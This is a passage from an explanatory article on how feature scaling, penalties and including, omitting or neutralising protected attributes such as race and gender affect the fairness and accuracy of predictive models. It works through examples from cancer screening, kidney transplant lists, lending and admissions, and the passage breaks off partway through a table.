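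Standardising the interaction column reduces the error in B to 1.01 in both cases. For the lasso, Larsson and Wallin recommend dividing an interaction between a yes-or-no feature and a continuous one by the variance of the first times the standard deviation of the second. In their simulations, the common practice of standardising the column shrank its coefficient too much unless the yes-or-no feature was nearly evenly split.

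### The cost of protecting rare features

Penalties reduce random error, so weakening them for rare features makes the estimates less precise. Suppose a ridge model is fitted to data on 1,000 pupils, 20 of whom moved school, and the residuals have a standard deviation of 1 mark. The estimated effect of moving has a standard error of 0.04 with 0/1 coding and 0.21 after standardising. The 0/1 estimate is more stable mainly because the penalty keeps it close to zero. Counting both bias and random error, standardising gives the better estimate only if the true effect is larger than about 0.24 marks. With 100,000 pupils and the same λ, that threshold falls to about 0.02.

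Another disadvantage of dividing by the variance is that it lets useless rare features into the lasso model. With 1,000 pupils and λ = 0.1, a useless feature that 2% of pupils have would get a nonzero coefficient about 66% of the time, compared with 0.2% after standardising. Larsson and Wallin proved that when features are divided by their variance, this probability approaches 100% as the feature becomes rarer.

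They suggest that analysts tune the strength of the scaling on held-out data. The best setting varied among the three real datasets they tried, and it hardly mattered for one of them. But analysts usually compute held-out error on pooled data. Predicting marks 0.41 too high for pupils who moved school raises the overall squared error by only about 0.3%, so tuning could easily miss it. An analyst who wants to protect a small group has to check that group's error separately.

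Another option is to leave the features unscaled and give each one its own penalty. This is necessary for the elastic net, which combines the ridge and lasso penalties, because no single way of scaling a rare feature corrects both. Larsson and Wallin solved the problem by making both penalties on a feature proportional to its variance.

Feature-specific penalties need a justification, because each one amounts to an assumption about the likely size of the feature's effect. In ridge regression, multiplying a standardised feature by 0.1 is the same as penalising it a hundred times as much, or assuming that its effect is typically ten times smaller. Earlier research could support such an assumption. Without a reason they can state in advance, analysts could adjust the penalties until they get the result they want.

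Leaving a feature's scale alone also affects how the lasso treats it. If an analyst standardises the continuous features but leaves yes-or-no features as zeros and ones, the lasso in effect treats a change from no to yes as comparable to four standard deviations of a continuous feature, even when the yes-or-no feature is evenly split. Larsson and Wallin followed the statistician Andrew Gelman in making that change comparable to two standard deviations in their experiments, but they advise basing the choice on knowledge of the data.

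### Experiments on scaling and fairness

Few experiments have tested how scaling affects different groups. Pinheiro and colleagues measured accuracy and use of computing resources, and Larsson and Wallin measured coefficients and overall prediction error.

The main recent exception is a study of 5,940 training runs by Parziale, Voria and colleagues (2025), *Fairness on a budget, across the board*. It tested common engineering practices, including min–max scaling, on datasets about reoffending, income, marketing, credit and crime. Min–max scaling was the most effective practice for making clustering fairer, especially on the income data, but the effects of all the practices depended on the dataset and the configuration. The clustering result fits the theory, since k-means depends on distances. The study compared the practices with models trained without any of them, so it does not show that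 min–max scaling is fairer than standardising.

Older experiments found that scaling had mostly small effects. *Fair Preprocessing* (2021) removed one step at a time from 37 sets of preprocessing steps and models and compared the predictions. Standardising made little difference to fairness in most cases. The paper's explanation is that scaling does not change how important a feature is to the model, which is true of trees but not of nearest neighbours.

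On credit data, min–max scaling raised the disadvantaged group's true-positive rate relative to the other group's by 12 percentage points in a nearest-neighbour model, while standardising raised it by 2.5 points. But another scaling method changed the relative rate by 8 points in XGBoost, a tree-based model that should be unaffected by scale. With only 1,000 records, chance may therefore explain much of the difference between min–max scaling and standardising.

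*One Model Many Scores* (2023) compared 61,440 ways of designing a model to predict who has public health insurance. The designs differed in nine decisions, including whether to standardise continuous features. Among the ten most important decisions and combinations of decisions, scaling appeared only once, combined with model type and the treatment of income. That combination explained 0.6% of the variation in fairness between racial groups. Two of the four model types were tree ensembles, which scaling barely affects, so averaging over all four would hide much of any effect scaling had on the other two.

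### Weighting records instead of features

In fairness research, "reweighting" usually means giving some people's records more influence during training. *Contextual Fairness-Aware Practices in ML* (Parziale, Voria and colleagues, 2025) describes a well-known method of this kind developed by Kamiran and Calders. Reweighting records solves a different problem from rescaling features.

In the lottery version of the tutoring example, omitting income led to average errors of −0.4 marks in group A and +1.6 in group B. If the school gives each record from B four times as much weight, so that the two groups count equally, the errors become −1 and +1. The larger error shrinks, but the gap between the groups stays at 2 marks because the model still has no information about income.

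Reweighting records is more useful when the model includes the feature but uses one coefficient for all groups. In the exam example, giving both groups equal total weight raises the additive model's coefficient on bus reliability from 0.1 to 0.5. The average squared error falls from 1.81 to 1.25 in B but rises from 1.01 to 1.25 in A. Adding an interaction between group and bus reliability would reduce both errors to 1.00.

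## Leaving out race, sex and other group attributes

In the exam example, an interaction with group removed all the avoidable error for bus users, but it required a record of each person's group. Many organisations deliberately keep such records away from their models. In 2019 a web entrepreneur complained that the Apple Card, which Goldman Sachs manages, had given him a credit limit 20 times his wife's, although they filed joint tax returns and she had the better credit score. MIT Technology Review's *There’s an easy way to make lending fairer for women* (2019) describes Goldman's defence that it did not consider gender when judging creditworthiness. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Anti-Discriminatory Measures Can Worsen AI Bias* reports that New York's financial regulator investigated and found no violation of fair-lending law because the company had not used gender data.

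Goldman's defence relies on an idea called fairness through unawareness. Danesi, Frigerio and colleagues (2026), in *Variable Selection in the Context of AI Fairness*, define it as the view that an algorithm is fair as long as it does not explicitly use protected attributes. The argument for it has two premises and a conclusion:

1. A model cannot use an attribute that it does not receive.
2. An attribute that a model does not use cannot make its predictions discriminate.
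3. Removing the attribute therefore makes the model fair.

When a model leaves out a group attribute, other features may still reveal it. The omission may also make the model systematically wrong about a group.

### How proxies take over the attribute's effect

Žliobaitė (2017), in *Fairness-aware machine learning*, invented a society where employers pay immigrants less than natives with the same education. Monthly salaries follow the equation

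salary = 1000 + 100 × years of education − 500 × immigrant,

where "immigrant" is 1 for immigrants and 0 for natives. The data cover five immigrants, who average 4 years of education, and five natives, who average 6.6.

Leaving out ethnicity changes the equation to salary = 602 + 128 × years of education. Immigrants have less education on average, so education becomes a proxy for ethnicity and its coefficient rises by 28, as the formula for omitted-variable bias predicts. Within each group, the model now overestimates how much salary rises with education.

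In this example, leaving out ethnicity reduces the gap between the groups, although Žliobaitė concludes that leaving out the attribute is "likely to amplify discrimination". Natives earn 760 more than immigrants on average, of which 260 is due to their additional education and 500 to the penalty for being an immigrant. Without ethnicity, the model predicts a gap of 333, so only 73 of the penalty remains. Leaving out ethnicity looks harmful only when compared with a model that ignores ethnicity but still gives education its true coefficient of 100.

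In least squares, the other features take over, on average, a share R² of the omitted attribute's effect, where R² is the share of the attribute's variance that they predict. Education predicts 14.6% of the variance in ethnicity, so on average 73 of the 500 penalty remains. The other 427 becomes a difference in average error between the groups. The model over-predicts immigrants' salaries by about 214 on average and under-predicts natives' salaries by the same amount.

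R² is usually low when a model has only a few features, so omitting an attribute that matters causes large group errors. With hundreds of features, R² may be close to 1, and the model then behaves almost as if it still had the attribute.

Whether the group errors do harm depends on why the attribute affects the outcome. If the 500 reflects employers' prejudice, a model that over-predicts immigrants' salaries corrects part of an injustice. But if the outcome were a disease and the coefficient reflected a real difference in risk, the same errors would mislead doctors about their patients' risk.

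In *A statistical framework for fair predictive algorithms*, Lum and Johndrow (2016) trained a random forest on records of defendants in Broward County, Florida, to predict re-arrest within two years without using race as an input. Black defendants still received probabilities above 50% much more often than other defendants did. This does not prove the model used proxies for race, because a defendant's criminal record may predict re-arrest in every group. But Lum and Johndrow point out that arrests are a biased measure of crime.

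They then transformed each feature so that it was unrelated to race, while keeping people's ranking within their own racial group. This eliminated almost all the racial difference in predictions without reducing accuracy. The AUC, which is the probability that a model gives a higher score to someone who has the outcome than to someone who doesn't, was 0.71 before and 0.72 after. The adjustment requires each person's race, so an organisation that had deleted the attribute could not have made it.

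### Cancer models with and without race

*Effect of race and ethnicity on advanced breast cancer risk prediction* (Kerlikowske, Chen and colleagues, 2025) is the largest recent test in medicine of leaving out group attributes. It examines a model that helps doctors decide how often a woman needs a mammogram and whether she needs additional imaging. The data cover 931,186 women and 1,870 advanced cancers.

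Among women who had annual mammograms, the model without race and ethnicity predicted 61% as many advanced cancers as occurred in Black women and 28% more than occurred in Asian women. When the model included race and ethnicity, the predicted and actual numbers matched in every group. The exact match is probably due in part to the method, since giving each group its own constant tends to remove the group's average error in the data used to fit the model.

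Removing race barely changed the overall AUC, which fell from 0.682 to 0.677. Among Black women, the AUC was slightly higher without race (0.656 compared with 0.653), so race was of almost no use for ranking Black women by risk. Race mainly raised or lowered the predictions for a whole group, which does not change the AUC within that group.

But those changes moved many women across the threshold for extra care. Of the Black women who developed advanced cancer with annual screening, the model with race had classified 75.3% as intermediate or high risk. Without race, the share fell to 47.5%. Among Asian women, the share rose from 6.1% to 16.7%. Including race also has a drawback for Black women, because it puts 58.5% of them overall in these categories, compared with 24.1% without race. Most of these women will never develop advanced breast cancer, and some will have false alarms and unnecessary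 biopsies.

An earlier study had less clear results. Khor, Haupt and colleagues (2023), in *Racial and Ethnic Bias in Risk Prediction Models for Colorectal Cancer Recurrence*, followed 4,230 patients who had surgery in Southern California. They compared a model without race and ethnicity to one that included both, plus an interaction between race and cancer stage. The table shows the results if doctors monitor everyone whose predicted three-year risk of recurrence is at least 5%. Net benefit weighs the recurrences found against the false alarms and is given as a percentage of the maximum possible.

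| Group | Missed recurrences, without / with race | False alarms, without / with race | Net benefit, without / with race |
|---|---|---|---|
| White | 3.1% / 7.9% | 69.1% / 64.1% | 62.7% / 60.4% |
| Black | 8.3% / 7.0% | 65.0% / 74.9% | 72.5% / 70.9% |
| Hispanic | 12.0% / 9.2% | 70.0% / 75.7% | 65.2% / 66.2% |
| Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander | 10.0% / 1.6% | 64.4% / 81.9% | 65.7% / 67.5% |

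Khor and colleagues conclude that including race made the model fairer on several measures. The model with race missed fewer recurrences in every minority group and was much better calibrated for Black patients. Without race, the model overestimated the risk of low-risk Black patients and underestimated that of high-risk ones. But including race also raised the largest gap in false-alarm rates from 5.6 to 17.8 percentage points and lowered the net benefit for both Black and white patients.

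Many of these differences are also uncertain. Only about 60 patients in the Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander group had a recurrence, so the fall in missed cases from 10.0% to 1.6% represents about five people.

Khor and colleagues also tried giving each group its own coefficients for every feature. This made predictions worse overall, and calibration was especially poor for the Asian, Hawaiian or Pacific Islander group, which had only 490 patients.

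### When a feature means different things in different groups

A model may also need the group attribute to interpret another feature correctly. In *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities*, Zink, Obermeyer and Pierson (2024) studied family history of colorectal cancer in 77,836 adults from the southeastern United States, 69% of them Black. Black participants were less likely than white participants to report a family history (5.9% versus 8.4%) and more likely to say they did not know. Yet a slightly larger share of Black participants developed the cancer within ten years.

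After adjusting for age, a reported family history raised the odds of cancer by 74% for white participants but made no difference for Black participants. This is probably because many Black participants with affected relatives had not reported them, so reporting no family history was weaker evidence of low risk. Zink and colleagues got similar results when they adjusted for income, education and insurance, and when they coded family history in other ways.

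A model without race has to apply the same family-history effect to everyone. The study's model raised the odds by 26% for anyone who reported a family history, which was too little for white participants and too much for Black participants. It also underestimated Black participants' risk overall. Adding race and its interaction with family history raised Black participants' share of the half with the highest predicted risk from 66.1% to 74.4%. Neither model predicted well, as the overall AUC rose only from 0.606 to 0.613.

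Including race can also make a model miss more Black and Hispanic patients. *Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* compared models that predict which emergency patients a hospital will admit. When race was included, the share of admitted patients whom the model correctly identified fell from 53.5% to 43.2% among Black patients and from 48.9% to 38.9% among Hispanic patients. Overall accuracy was 76.75% with or without race.

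One possible explanation is label bias. Doctors decide who is admitted, but not who gets cancer. If they admitted Black patients less often than equally ill white patients, a model that includes race would learn to predict fewer admissions for Black patients. But if admissions reflected medical need, the lower predictions for Black patients could be accurate on average, and the model could still miss more of those who were admitted. The sensitivities alone cannot distinguish between these explanations.

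### How much patients gain

A more accurate risk estimate helps a patient only if it leads to a better decision. Coots, Saghafian and colleagues (2023), in *Reevaluating the Role of Race and Ethnicity in Diabetes Screening*, found that including race and ethnicity made predictions of diabetes substantially more accurate but brought surprisingly modest clinical gains. Most people received the same recommendation with or without this information. Those whose recommendation changed tended to be close to the threshold, where screening and not screening are about equally good.

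Suppose screening is worthwhile for anyone with a risk above 1.5%. A patient with a true risk of 1.7% but an estimate of 1.4% misses out on screening. The loss is small because, at 1.7%, the benefits of screening only just exceed its drawbacks.

The same researchers extended this analysis to heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. HealthDay's *Small Clinical Benefit Seen for Race-Aware Over Unaware Risk Predictions* (2024) reports that the benefit of including race was again smaller than expected. *A Framework for Considering the Value of Race and Ethnicity* (2025) adds that the benefit may be larger when doctors use the predictions to ration care. The researchers also used a simple measure of benefit and assumed that the models with race were accurate.

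This is a good reason not to judge removal by calibration alone, but it may not apply to Kerlikowske and colleagues' model. Removing race lowered that model's predicted risk for Black women by almost 40% on average with annual screening. Women whose estimates are that far off may not be close to the threshold. The study did not measure how many advanced cancers or deaths the additional screening would prevent, so the size of the benefit is unknown.

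### Lending without race or gender

In lending, removing attributes has helped one protected group and harmed another. *Algorithmic Bias in Lending* (Coots, Bartlett and colleagues, 2025) examined 79,251 personal loans that an American online platform made in 2019. The platform's model did not use race or gender. For the audit, the platform estimated borrowers' race from their surnames and addresses, and their gender from their first names.

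If a lender sets interest rates according to risk, loans to different groups should earn similar returns. In the study, loans to women earned 9.1% a year and loans to men 8.3%, which suggests that women paid too much for their level of risk. Loans to Black borrowers earned 7.7%, compared with 8.3% to 8.8% for white, Hispanic and Asian borrowers, so Black borrowers seem to have paid too little for theirs.

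The platform withheld its risk scores, so Coots and colleagues trained their own model on the same features. Without race and gender, the model overestimated women's risk of default and underestimated Black borrowers' risk. Adding both attributes corrected these errors, though the AUC hardly changed (0.665 and 0.667). Adding them would have raised the approval rate for women by 1.5 percentage points and lowered it for Black applicants by 3. The average interest rate for Black borrowers would have risen by 0.8 percentage points.

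The group-error formula shows why leaving out an attribute can help or harm a group. It harms the group only if the remaining features make its members look worse than they are. Women defaulted less often than their other features suggested, while Black borrowers defaulted more often. Coots and colleagues also found that neither risk aversion nor differences in how people shop for loans explained the gaps in profit.

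In *Antidiscrimination Laws, Artificial Intelligence, and Gender Bias*, Kelley, Ovchinnikov and colleagues (2022) found that banning the use of gender harmed women. They simulated lending under different legal rules, using data on more than 300,000 borrowers from the lender Home Credit. INSEAD Knowledge gives the example of a woman with three years of work experience who is as creditworthy as a man with five. A model without gender data treats her three years of experience as it would a typical borrower's, and rejects her.

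Without gender, discrimination was nearly 2.8 times as high as with it. The researchers measured discrimination by comparing how often approved men and women repaid their loans. The change in rejection rates is easier to interpret, because groups with different levels of risk can have different repayment rates even when every prediction is accurate. According to Smith School of Business' *AI Bias*, using gender would have reduced women's rejection rates by 30% to 50% without affecting men's. Banning gender reduced profits by only about 0.25%, so a lender would have little financial reason to notice the problem.

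Kelley and colleagues also found that omitted-variable bias drove discrimination in their traditional statistical models but not in their machine-learning models. In the machine-learning models, discrimination arose because removing gender changed how the analysts constructed and selected the other features. A feature that is informative only in combination with gender may look uninformative once gender is removed, so the selection procedure drops it too, causing exclusion bias.

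A second model could infer an applicant's gender from the remaining features with up to 91% accuracy, and using the inferred gender reduced discrimination by almost 70%. The lending model could in principle have found the same patterns but still made errors, so a model with proxies available will not necessarily use them well.

The American platform approved loans automatically, but many models only advise a person, who may see the attribute that the model lacks. Gillis, McLaughlin and Spiess (2021), in *On the Fairness of Machine-Assisted Human Decisions*, asked people to estimate how well others had done on a maths test. Participants saw each test-taker's age, gender and education, plus an average score for similar people. When that average combined men and women, participants rated women lower than men, although women had actually done better. The difference in ratings disappeared when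 the average was calculated separately for each gender. Gillis and colleagues attribute the lower ratings mainly to participants misunderstanding how education relates to performance among women, a mistake that the combined average gave them no information to correct.

### The case for removal

The strongest argument for removal is that people should not be treated worse because of the average behaviour of others in their group. If the lending model includes race, a Black borrower who always repays could pay more than a white borrower with an otherwise identical application. Coots and colleagues suggest that differences in default may arise partly because some groups have less access to informal financial support. If so, higher prices would charge Black borrowers more because of a disadvantage they did not cause, and this objection holds even if including race makes the model more accurate.

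Race is also a crude feature. In Khor and colleagues' data, race came from membership records, preferred language and birth certificates, and Asian, Hawaiian and Pacific Islander patients were grouped together. They excluded patients recorded as multiracial or "other" because there were too few of them. A model built this way has no suitable category for those patients, and it puts people with very different ancestries and lives in the same category. Its coefficients can also become outdated when the groups' circumstances change, which Khani and Liang showed for the group attribute in general.

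Race may stand in for something that doctors could measure directly. AAFP's *Research Supports Moving Away from Reliance on Race as a Risk Factor* describes the debate over whether to diagnose anaemia at different blood values in Black and white patients. In some studies, racial differences were no longer significant after researchers accounted for diet and socioeconomic status. The World Health Organization and two American medical bodies now advise against separate cut-offs.

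Asking about race can also damage trust. In Undark's *Medicine’s Move Toward Race-Neutral Risk Assessments* (2026), a doctor recalls that a question on the screen, "Black, White, or other?", threatened to spoil an otherwise good visit. Patients who suspect their race will affect their care may be less willing to follow advice or share information. The cancer studies did not measure this effect, so their comparisons may understate the benefits of removing race.

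Removing a group attribute does not always make predictions much worse, either. *Clinical Algorithms and the Legacy of Race-Based Correction*, a 2025 review, describes calculators for childbirth and heart disease that remained about as accurate after their developers removed race. The group-error formula predicts this result when the other features account for most of the difference between groups.

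### What happened when race left the kidney equations

The best-known harm from including race occurred in kidney care. Doctors use the blood level of creatinine, a waste product that muscles release, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. Older equations raised the estimate by about 16% for Black patients, who were assumed to have more muscle on average.

In the United States, patients can start to accumulate waiting time for a transplant when their estimate falls below 20. A Black patient with an unadjusted estimate of 18 would get an adjusted one of 20.9, and would not qualify until the unadjusted estimate fell to about 17. For someone whose kidneys were failing slowly, that drop could take years. As *Care of Adults with Advanced Chronic Kidney Disease* explains, the transplant network required race-neutral estimates for all new registrations from June 2022. Centres later had to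 correct the waiting times of Black patients already on the list.

*A Single-Center Assessment of the Race Neutral eGFR Calculation* measured the results of this correction at one transplant centre. Of 274 eligible Black patients, 109 gained waiting time. The average gain was 2.7 years and the median was 1.7 years. One patient gained 21 years. But 104 gained nothing because the centre could not find the laboratory records needed to show when they would have qualified. Another 26 had already received a transplant, and nine had died.

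The study shows that many patients had lost a lot of time, but it does not show how many got a kidney sooner as a result. Since kidneys are scarce, moving some patients up the list also moves others down.

Removing race reduced accuracy. Khor and colleagues cite studies in which an equation without race underestimated kidney function more in Black patients than in white ones. An underestimate can help a patient join the transplant list but may lead to the wrong care in other situations. The kidney case therefore supports removing a harmful adjustment, but it doesn't show that the race-neutral equation is equally accurate for everyone. If the adjustment was meant to account for differences in muscle, measuring muscle would be better than using a racial average.

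### Training with the attribute, then neutralising it

There is a middle course between using an attribute and deleting it. The economists Devin Pope and Justin Sydnor proposed it in 2011 for models that profile people statistically. It has three steps:

1. Train the model with the attribute, so that the other features don't have to act as proxies for it.
2. When making predictions, replace the attribute's effect with the same constant for everyone.
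3. Choose the constant so that the predictions have the right overall level.

In Žliobaitė's example, training with ethnicity gives education its true coefficient of 100. The analyst then has to replace the term −500 × immigrant with a constant. With a constant of 0, everyone's predicted salary is that of a native, and with −500 it is that of an immigrant. Žliobaitė suggests using the average effect over both groups, which is −250 here because half the people are immigrants. The neutralised model is then salary = 750 + 100 × years of education.

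| Model | Prediction with 1 year of education | Prediction with 10 years | Average gap between natives and immigrants | Typical error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With ethnicity | 1,100 (native) or 600 (immigrant) | 2,000 (native) or 1,500 (immigrant) | 760 | 0 |
| Ethnicity omitted | 730 | 1,882 | 333 | 231 |
| Ethnicity neutralised | 850 | 1,750 | 260 | 250 |

The typical error is the square root of the average squared residual. Neutralising ethnicity raises it from 0 to 250, which is 8% more than if the analyst had omitted ethnicity. But these errors are relative to salaries that reflect prejudice. If natives' pay is the fair standard, a neutralised model with a constant of 0 predicts fair salaries perfectly.

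*Eliminating Latent Discrimination* (Ghili, Kazemi and Karbasi, 2018) tested a version of this method called train-then-mask. It sets the attribute to the same value for everyone, using the value that gives the highest accuracy on held-out data. The table shows the results with linear classifiers. The gap is the difference between groups in the share of people who receive the positive prediction.

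| Data and attribute | Accuracy: included / omitted / neutralised | Gap in percentage points: included / omitted / neutralised |
|---|---|---|
| Income, by sex | 82.5% / 82.4% / 82.3% | 17.0 / 16.3 / 9.2 |
| Credit risk, by age | 75% / 73% / 74% | 26 / 23 / 19 |
| Reoffending, by race | 76.8% / 76.5% / 76.6% | 35 / 22 / 20 |

Neutralising reduced the gap in all three datasets, with little loss of accuracy. In the income data, simply deleting sex had almost no effect, which suggests that other features were standing in for it. But neutralising narrowed the gap in that dataset mostly by lowering the share of men predicted to have high incomes, from 24.3% with sex omitted to 18.8%. The share of women rose only from 8.0% to 9.6%. In reality, 31% of the men and 11% of the women had high incomes.

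The method's guarantee requires that the attribute does not change how the model ranks people within a group, a condition that interactions can violate. In the exam example, bus reliability matters only in group B, so treating everyone as a member of group A would remove its effect completely. A method from research on discrimination-free insurance pricing instead calculates a customer's price in each group and averages these prices, weighting them by the groups' shares of all customers. For the exam model, this would give bus reliability a coefficient of 0.1 for everyone. The squared error in group B would then be 1.81, no better than without an interaction.

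Neutralising also makes group errors larger when the attribute reflects a real difference. In the version of the tutoring example with free sessions, omitting both income and group gives average errors of +0.25 marks in group A and −1.0 in group B. Training with the group attribute and then neutralising it doubles both errors, to +0.5 and −2.0, because the proxies no longer capture part of the real difference between the groups. Ghili and colleagues acknowledge that methods for preventing proxying, including their own, do not produce calibrated predictions.

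An analyst therefore needs to know why the attribute matters before choosing this method. It suits predicting salaries distorted by prejudice much better than predicting the risk of advanced breast cancer. Neutralising race in the breast cancer model would still leave its estimates of Black women's risk too low on average, because the model would no longer use the information that corrected them.

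### What the law allows

American credit law restricts all of these options. As Coots and colleagues described it in December 2025, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act and the Fair Housing Act prohibit disparate treatment, meaning that lenders cannot base decisions on race or gender. Courts have also applied these laws to disparate impact, where a neutral practice creates disparities that creditworthiness does not justify. A model that omits race and gender can therefore comply with the ban on disparate treatment and still have an unlawful disparate impact, but using those attributes to correct the impact would also be unlawful. In November 2025, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau proposed dropping disparate impact from its rules under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act while leaving the ban on disparate treatment in place.

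Lenders are generally not allowed to collect race or gender from applicants for loans other than mortgages, so they can't train a model on the recorded attributes and then neutralise them. Auditors also have to infer group membership from names and addresses, and errors in these inferences can hide part of a disparity.

European rules distinguish more clearly between testing a model and making decisions with it. The EU's data protection law gives special protection to data on race, religion and health, among other things, but not to sex or age. As an exception, the AI Act lets developers of high-risk systems process specially protected data when this is strictly necessary to detect and correct bias. They must first establish that other data, such as synthetic or anonymised records, would not be enough. They must also restrict access to the protected data and delete it once they have corrected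 the bias.

The Digital Omnibus, which amended the AI Act in July 2026, also dealt with this exception. The European Commission originally proposed extending it to other AI systems and to organisations that use systems they did not develop. The exception is for finding and correcting bias, and does not give a bank or hospital general permission to treat people differently because of their race.

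## Does keeping every feature make a model fairer?

Deleting race or gender can worsen a model's errors for the people the deletion is meant to protect, and deleting other features can cause exclusion bias. One response is to keep every feature. Danesi and colleagues recommend first training a model on every variable that might be relevant, partly to avoid missing patterns in minority groups.

### The case for keeping everything

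With unlimited data, correct labels and a flexible model that includes the group attribute, an extra feature cannot raise the squared error of any group. Take the members of a group who have the same values on the existing features, and let m₁ be their average outcome. Let m₂ be the average among those who also have the same value on the new feature. These averages are the best possible predictions without and with the new feature, and within each group

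squared error without the feature = squared error with it + average of (m₂ − m₁)².

The last term is an average of squares, so it is never negative. In the exam example, adding bus reliability and its interaction with group improved predictions for bus users without making anyone else's worse.

There is also a practical reason to keep every feature in the dataset, though not necessarily in the model. An analyst can check whether a feature helps a group only while the feature is still in the dataset, and can always drop it from the model later.

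The mathematical argument fails if any of its conditions is not met. If the model lacks the group attribute, a feature that relates differently to the outcome in different groups can raise one group's error, as bus reliability did for students who walk. With limited data, useless features add random error. Ten of them raise the squared error by about 2% in a regression on 500 students, but by about 25% in a separate regression on 50.

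Keeping a feature can widen the gap in error between groups even if it raises no group's error. A feature that is informative only about the majority, for example, improves predictions only for the majority.

### A theorem about simple models

Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018), in *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, made a stronger argument for keeping features when an organisation ranks people and selects those at the top. In one of their examples, a college simplifies its ranking by ignoring admission essays. Applicants from poorly funded schools write strong essays less often, but those who do can no longer benefit from them.

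Their theory has an advantaged group, A, and a disadvantaged group, D. It assumes that:

- applicants with the same features are equally qualified, whichever group they belong to
- the ratio of A's members to D's rises with every step up in qualifications
- different sets of applicants never have exactly the same average qualifications by coincidence
- each prediction is the true average for the applicants who receive it

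Here, a simple model sorts applicants into cells by fixing the values of some features and ignoring the rest. The prediction for everyone in a cell is the cell's average, and at least one cell contains people with different qualifications. Deleting columns and using a small decision tree both produce such models.

Suppose each group has 100 applicants, as follows:

| Test score and essay | First-year grade | Applicants in A | Applicants in D |
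|---|---|---|---|
| High score, strong essay | 3.6 | 40 | 10 |
| High score, weak essay | 2.8 | 20 | 10 |
| Low score, strong essay | 2.6 | 20 | 20 |
| Low score, weak essay | 2.0 | 20 | 60 |

If the college ignores essays, it can only separate the 80 high scorers, who average 3.3, from the 120 low scorers, who average 2.2. With 50 places, it has to choose among the high scorers at random. The next table compares this with three other ways of filling the 50 places.

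| How the college ranks applicants | Average grade of those admitted | Share from D |
|---|---|---|
| By test score | 3.30 | 25% |
| By test score, after first admitting D's high scorers with strong essays | 3.33 | 31% |
| By test score and group | 3.33 | 0% |
| By test score and essay | 3.60 | 20% |

Kleinberg and Mullainathan proved that every simple model can be improved in the way the second row illustrates. For any simple model, another rule does at least as well on both the average grade and D's share for every number of places, and better on both for some number of places. A simple model is therefore never the best compromise between the two goals. They construct the better rule by moving some of D's strongest applicants up the ranking, some of A's weakest applicants down, or both.

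A second theorem explains the third row. Adding the group attribute to a simple model that ignores it raises the average grade and lowers D's share. High scorers average 3.33 in A but 3.20 in D, because a smaller share of D's high scorers have strong essays. A college that cares only about grades would therefore fill every place from A. If the college read the essays, knowing an applicant's group would not improve its predictions, so ignoring the essays gives it a reason to discriminate.

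Kleinberg and Mullainathan see a parallel in a field experiment by Agan and Starr on laws that stop American employers from asking about criminal records. Racial disparities in callbacks to job applicants grew after the laws took effect, possibly because employers who could no longer see criminal records relied more on race.

A limit on the number of features can make the group attribute more useful than any single feature that determines the outcome. Suppose applicants are qualified if they have at least two of three skills, and 90% of group A but only 10% of group D have each skill, independently of the others. If a college admits half of all applicants on the basis of one skill, 91.0% of those it admits will be qualified. If it instead admits everyone in group A, 97.2% will be. An automatic search for the best single feature would therefore choose the group attribute, although group has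 no effect on qualification once all three skills are known.

A model that uses every feature is not necessarily fairer. In the table, using both test scores and essays gives the highest grades, but it admits a smaller share from D than using test scores alone. The rule that improves both grades and D's share treats applicants differently by group, which may be illegal. For some simple models, the better rule also has to admit some applicants and reject other, identical ones at random.

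The assumption about disadvantage also requires more than a lower average in D. Kleinberg and Mullainathan constructed a case where qualifications average 0.182 in A and 0.174 in D, but D has the higher average both among people who have a certain feature (0.825 compared with 0.72) and among those who lack it (0.05 compared with 0.047). Statisticians call this reversal Simpson's paradox. In this case, adding the group attribute to a model with that one feature helps D, and no other rule improves on the result in both respects.

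The theorems do not cover linear models, which weight features instead of sorting people into cells. Kleinberg and Mullainathan leave open whether similar results hold for them.

### Counting the possible outcomes

Danesi and colleagues argue more generally for keeping sensitive variables, but they don't test the argument with an experiment. A model trained without these variables may be less fair than the full model, equally fair or fairer. Because the full model is at least as fair in two of these three cases, they conclude that it is "usually preferable or, at worst, equivalent".

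But counting the cases doesn't show how likely each one is. The same count also supports the opposite conclusion, because the reduced model is fairer in one case and equally fair in another.

Where the reduced model is fairer, an analyst who has kept the sensitive variables can identify the people whom the full model treats unfairly and give them the reduced model's predictions instead. This raises the average squared error by at most those people's share of the population times the reduced model's largest squared error for any of them. If they are 5% of applicants and the reduced model's predictions for them are off by at most 0.4 grade points, the increase is at most 0.05 × 0.4² = 0.008.

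This solution uses different models for different people based on their sensitive attributes, which raises the legal and moral objections to using those attributes at all. It also assumes that an analyst can judge fairness one person at a time, but equal opportunity, for example, depends on the true-positive rates of whole groups.

Danesi and colleagues would let an analyst drop variables from the final model to minimise prediction error, and argue that variables dropped for this reason would not significantly affect fairness. The exam example shows why that argument is wrong, since selection on pooled data can easily drop the feature needed to predict accurately for bus users.

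They also suggest a way to check whether a sensitive attribute influences a model. An analyst picks a person at random, creates 100,000 records that differ only in that attribute, and sees whether the predictions change. Testing one person is not enough. In the exam model with an interaction, changing a student's group affects the prediction unless the student's bus reliability is average.

### A feature that helps one group and misleads another

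Extra features can do harm when a model has too little data to learn what they mean. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) studies spurious features, which may be correlated with the outcome but do not determine it. For example, a model that detects abusive comments may learn to treat the word "gay" as a sign of abuse.

In the simplest example, the outcome is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ and the spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, where α is a fixed number. The spurious feature adds no information, because z₁ and z₂ already determine the outcome. But the training data contain only one record, with z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many sets of coefficients fit this record perfectly, and the model uses the set with the smallest sum of squared coefficients. Gradient descent tends to produce the same solution when there are more features than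 records.

Without s, the model gives z₁ a coefficient of 2 and z₂ a coefficient of 0, so the sum of squares is 4. With s, it can reduce the sum to 2 by giving z₁ and s a coefficient of 1 each. Since s = z₁ + αz₂, it then predicts

z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂.

A person with z₁ = 1 and z₂ = 1 has a true outcome of 4. The model without s predicts 2, and the model with s predicts 2 + α. Keeping s makes the prediction more accurate if α is between 0 and 4, and less accurate if α is negative or greater than 4.

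With a third feature, keeping s can help one group and hurt another. Let y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃ and s = z₁ + 2z₂ − 2z₃, and suppose the only training record has z₂ = z₃ = 0. The model with s estimates the effect of z₂ correctly but gives z₃ the wrong sign.

| Person | True outcome | Prediction with s | Prediction without s |
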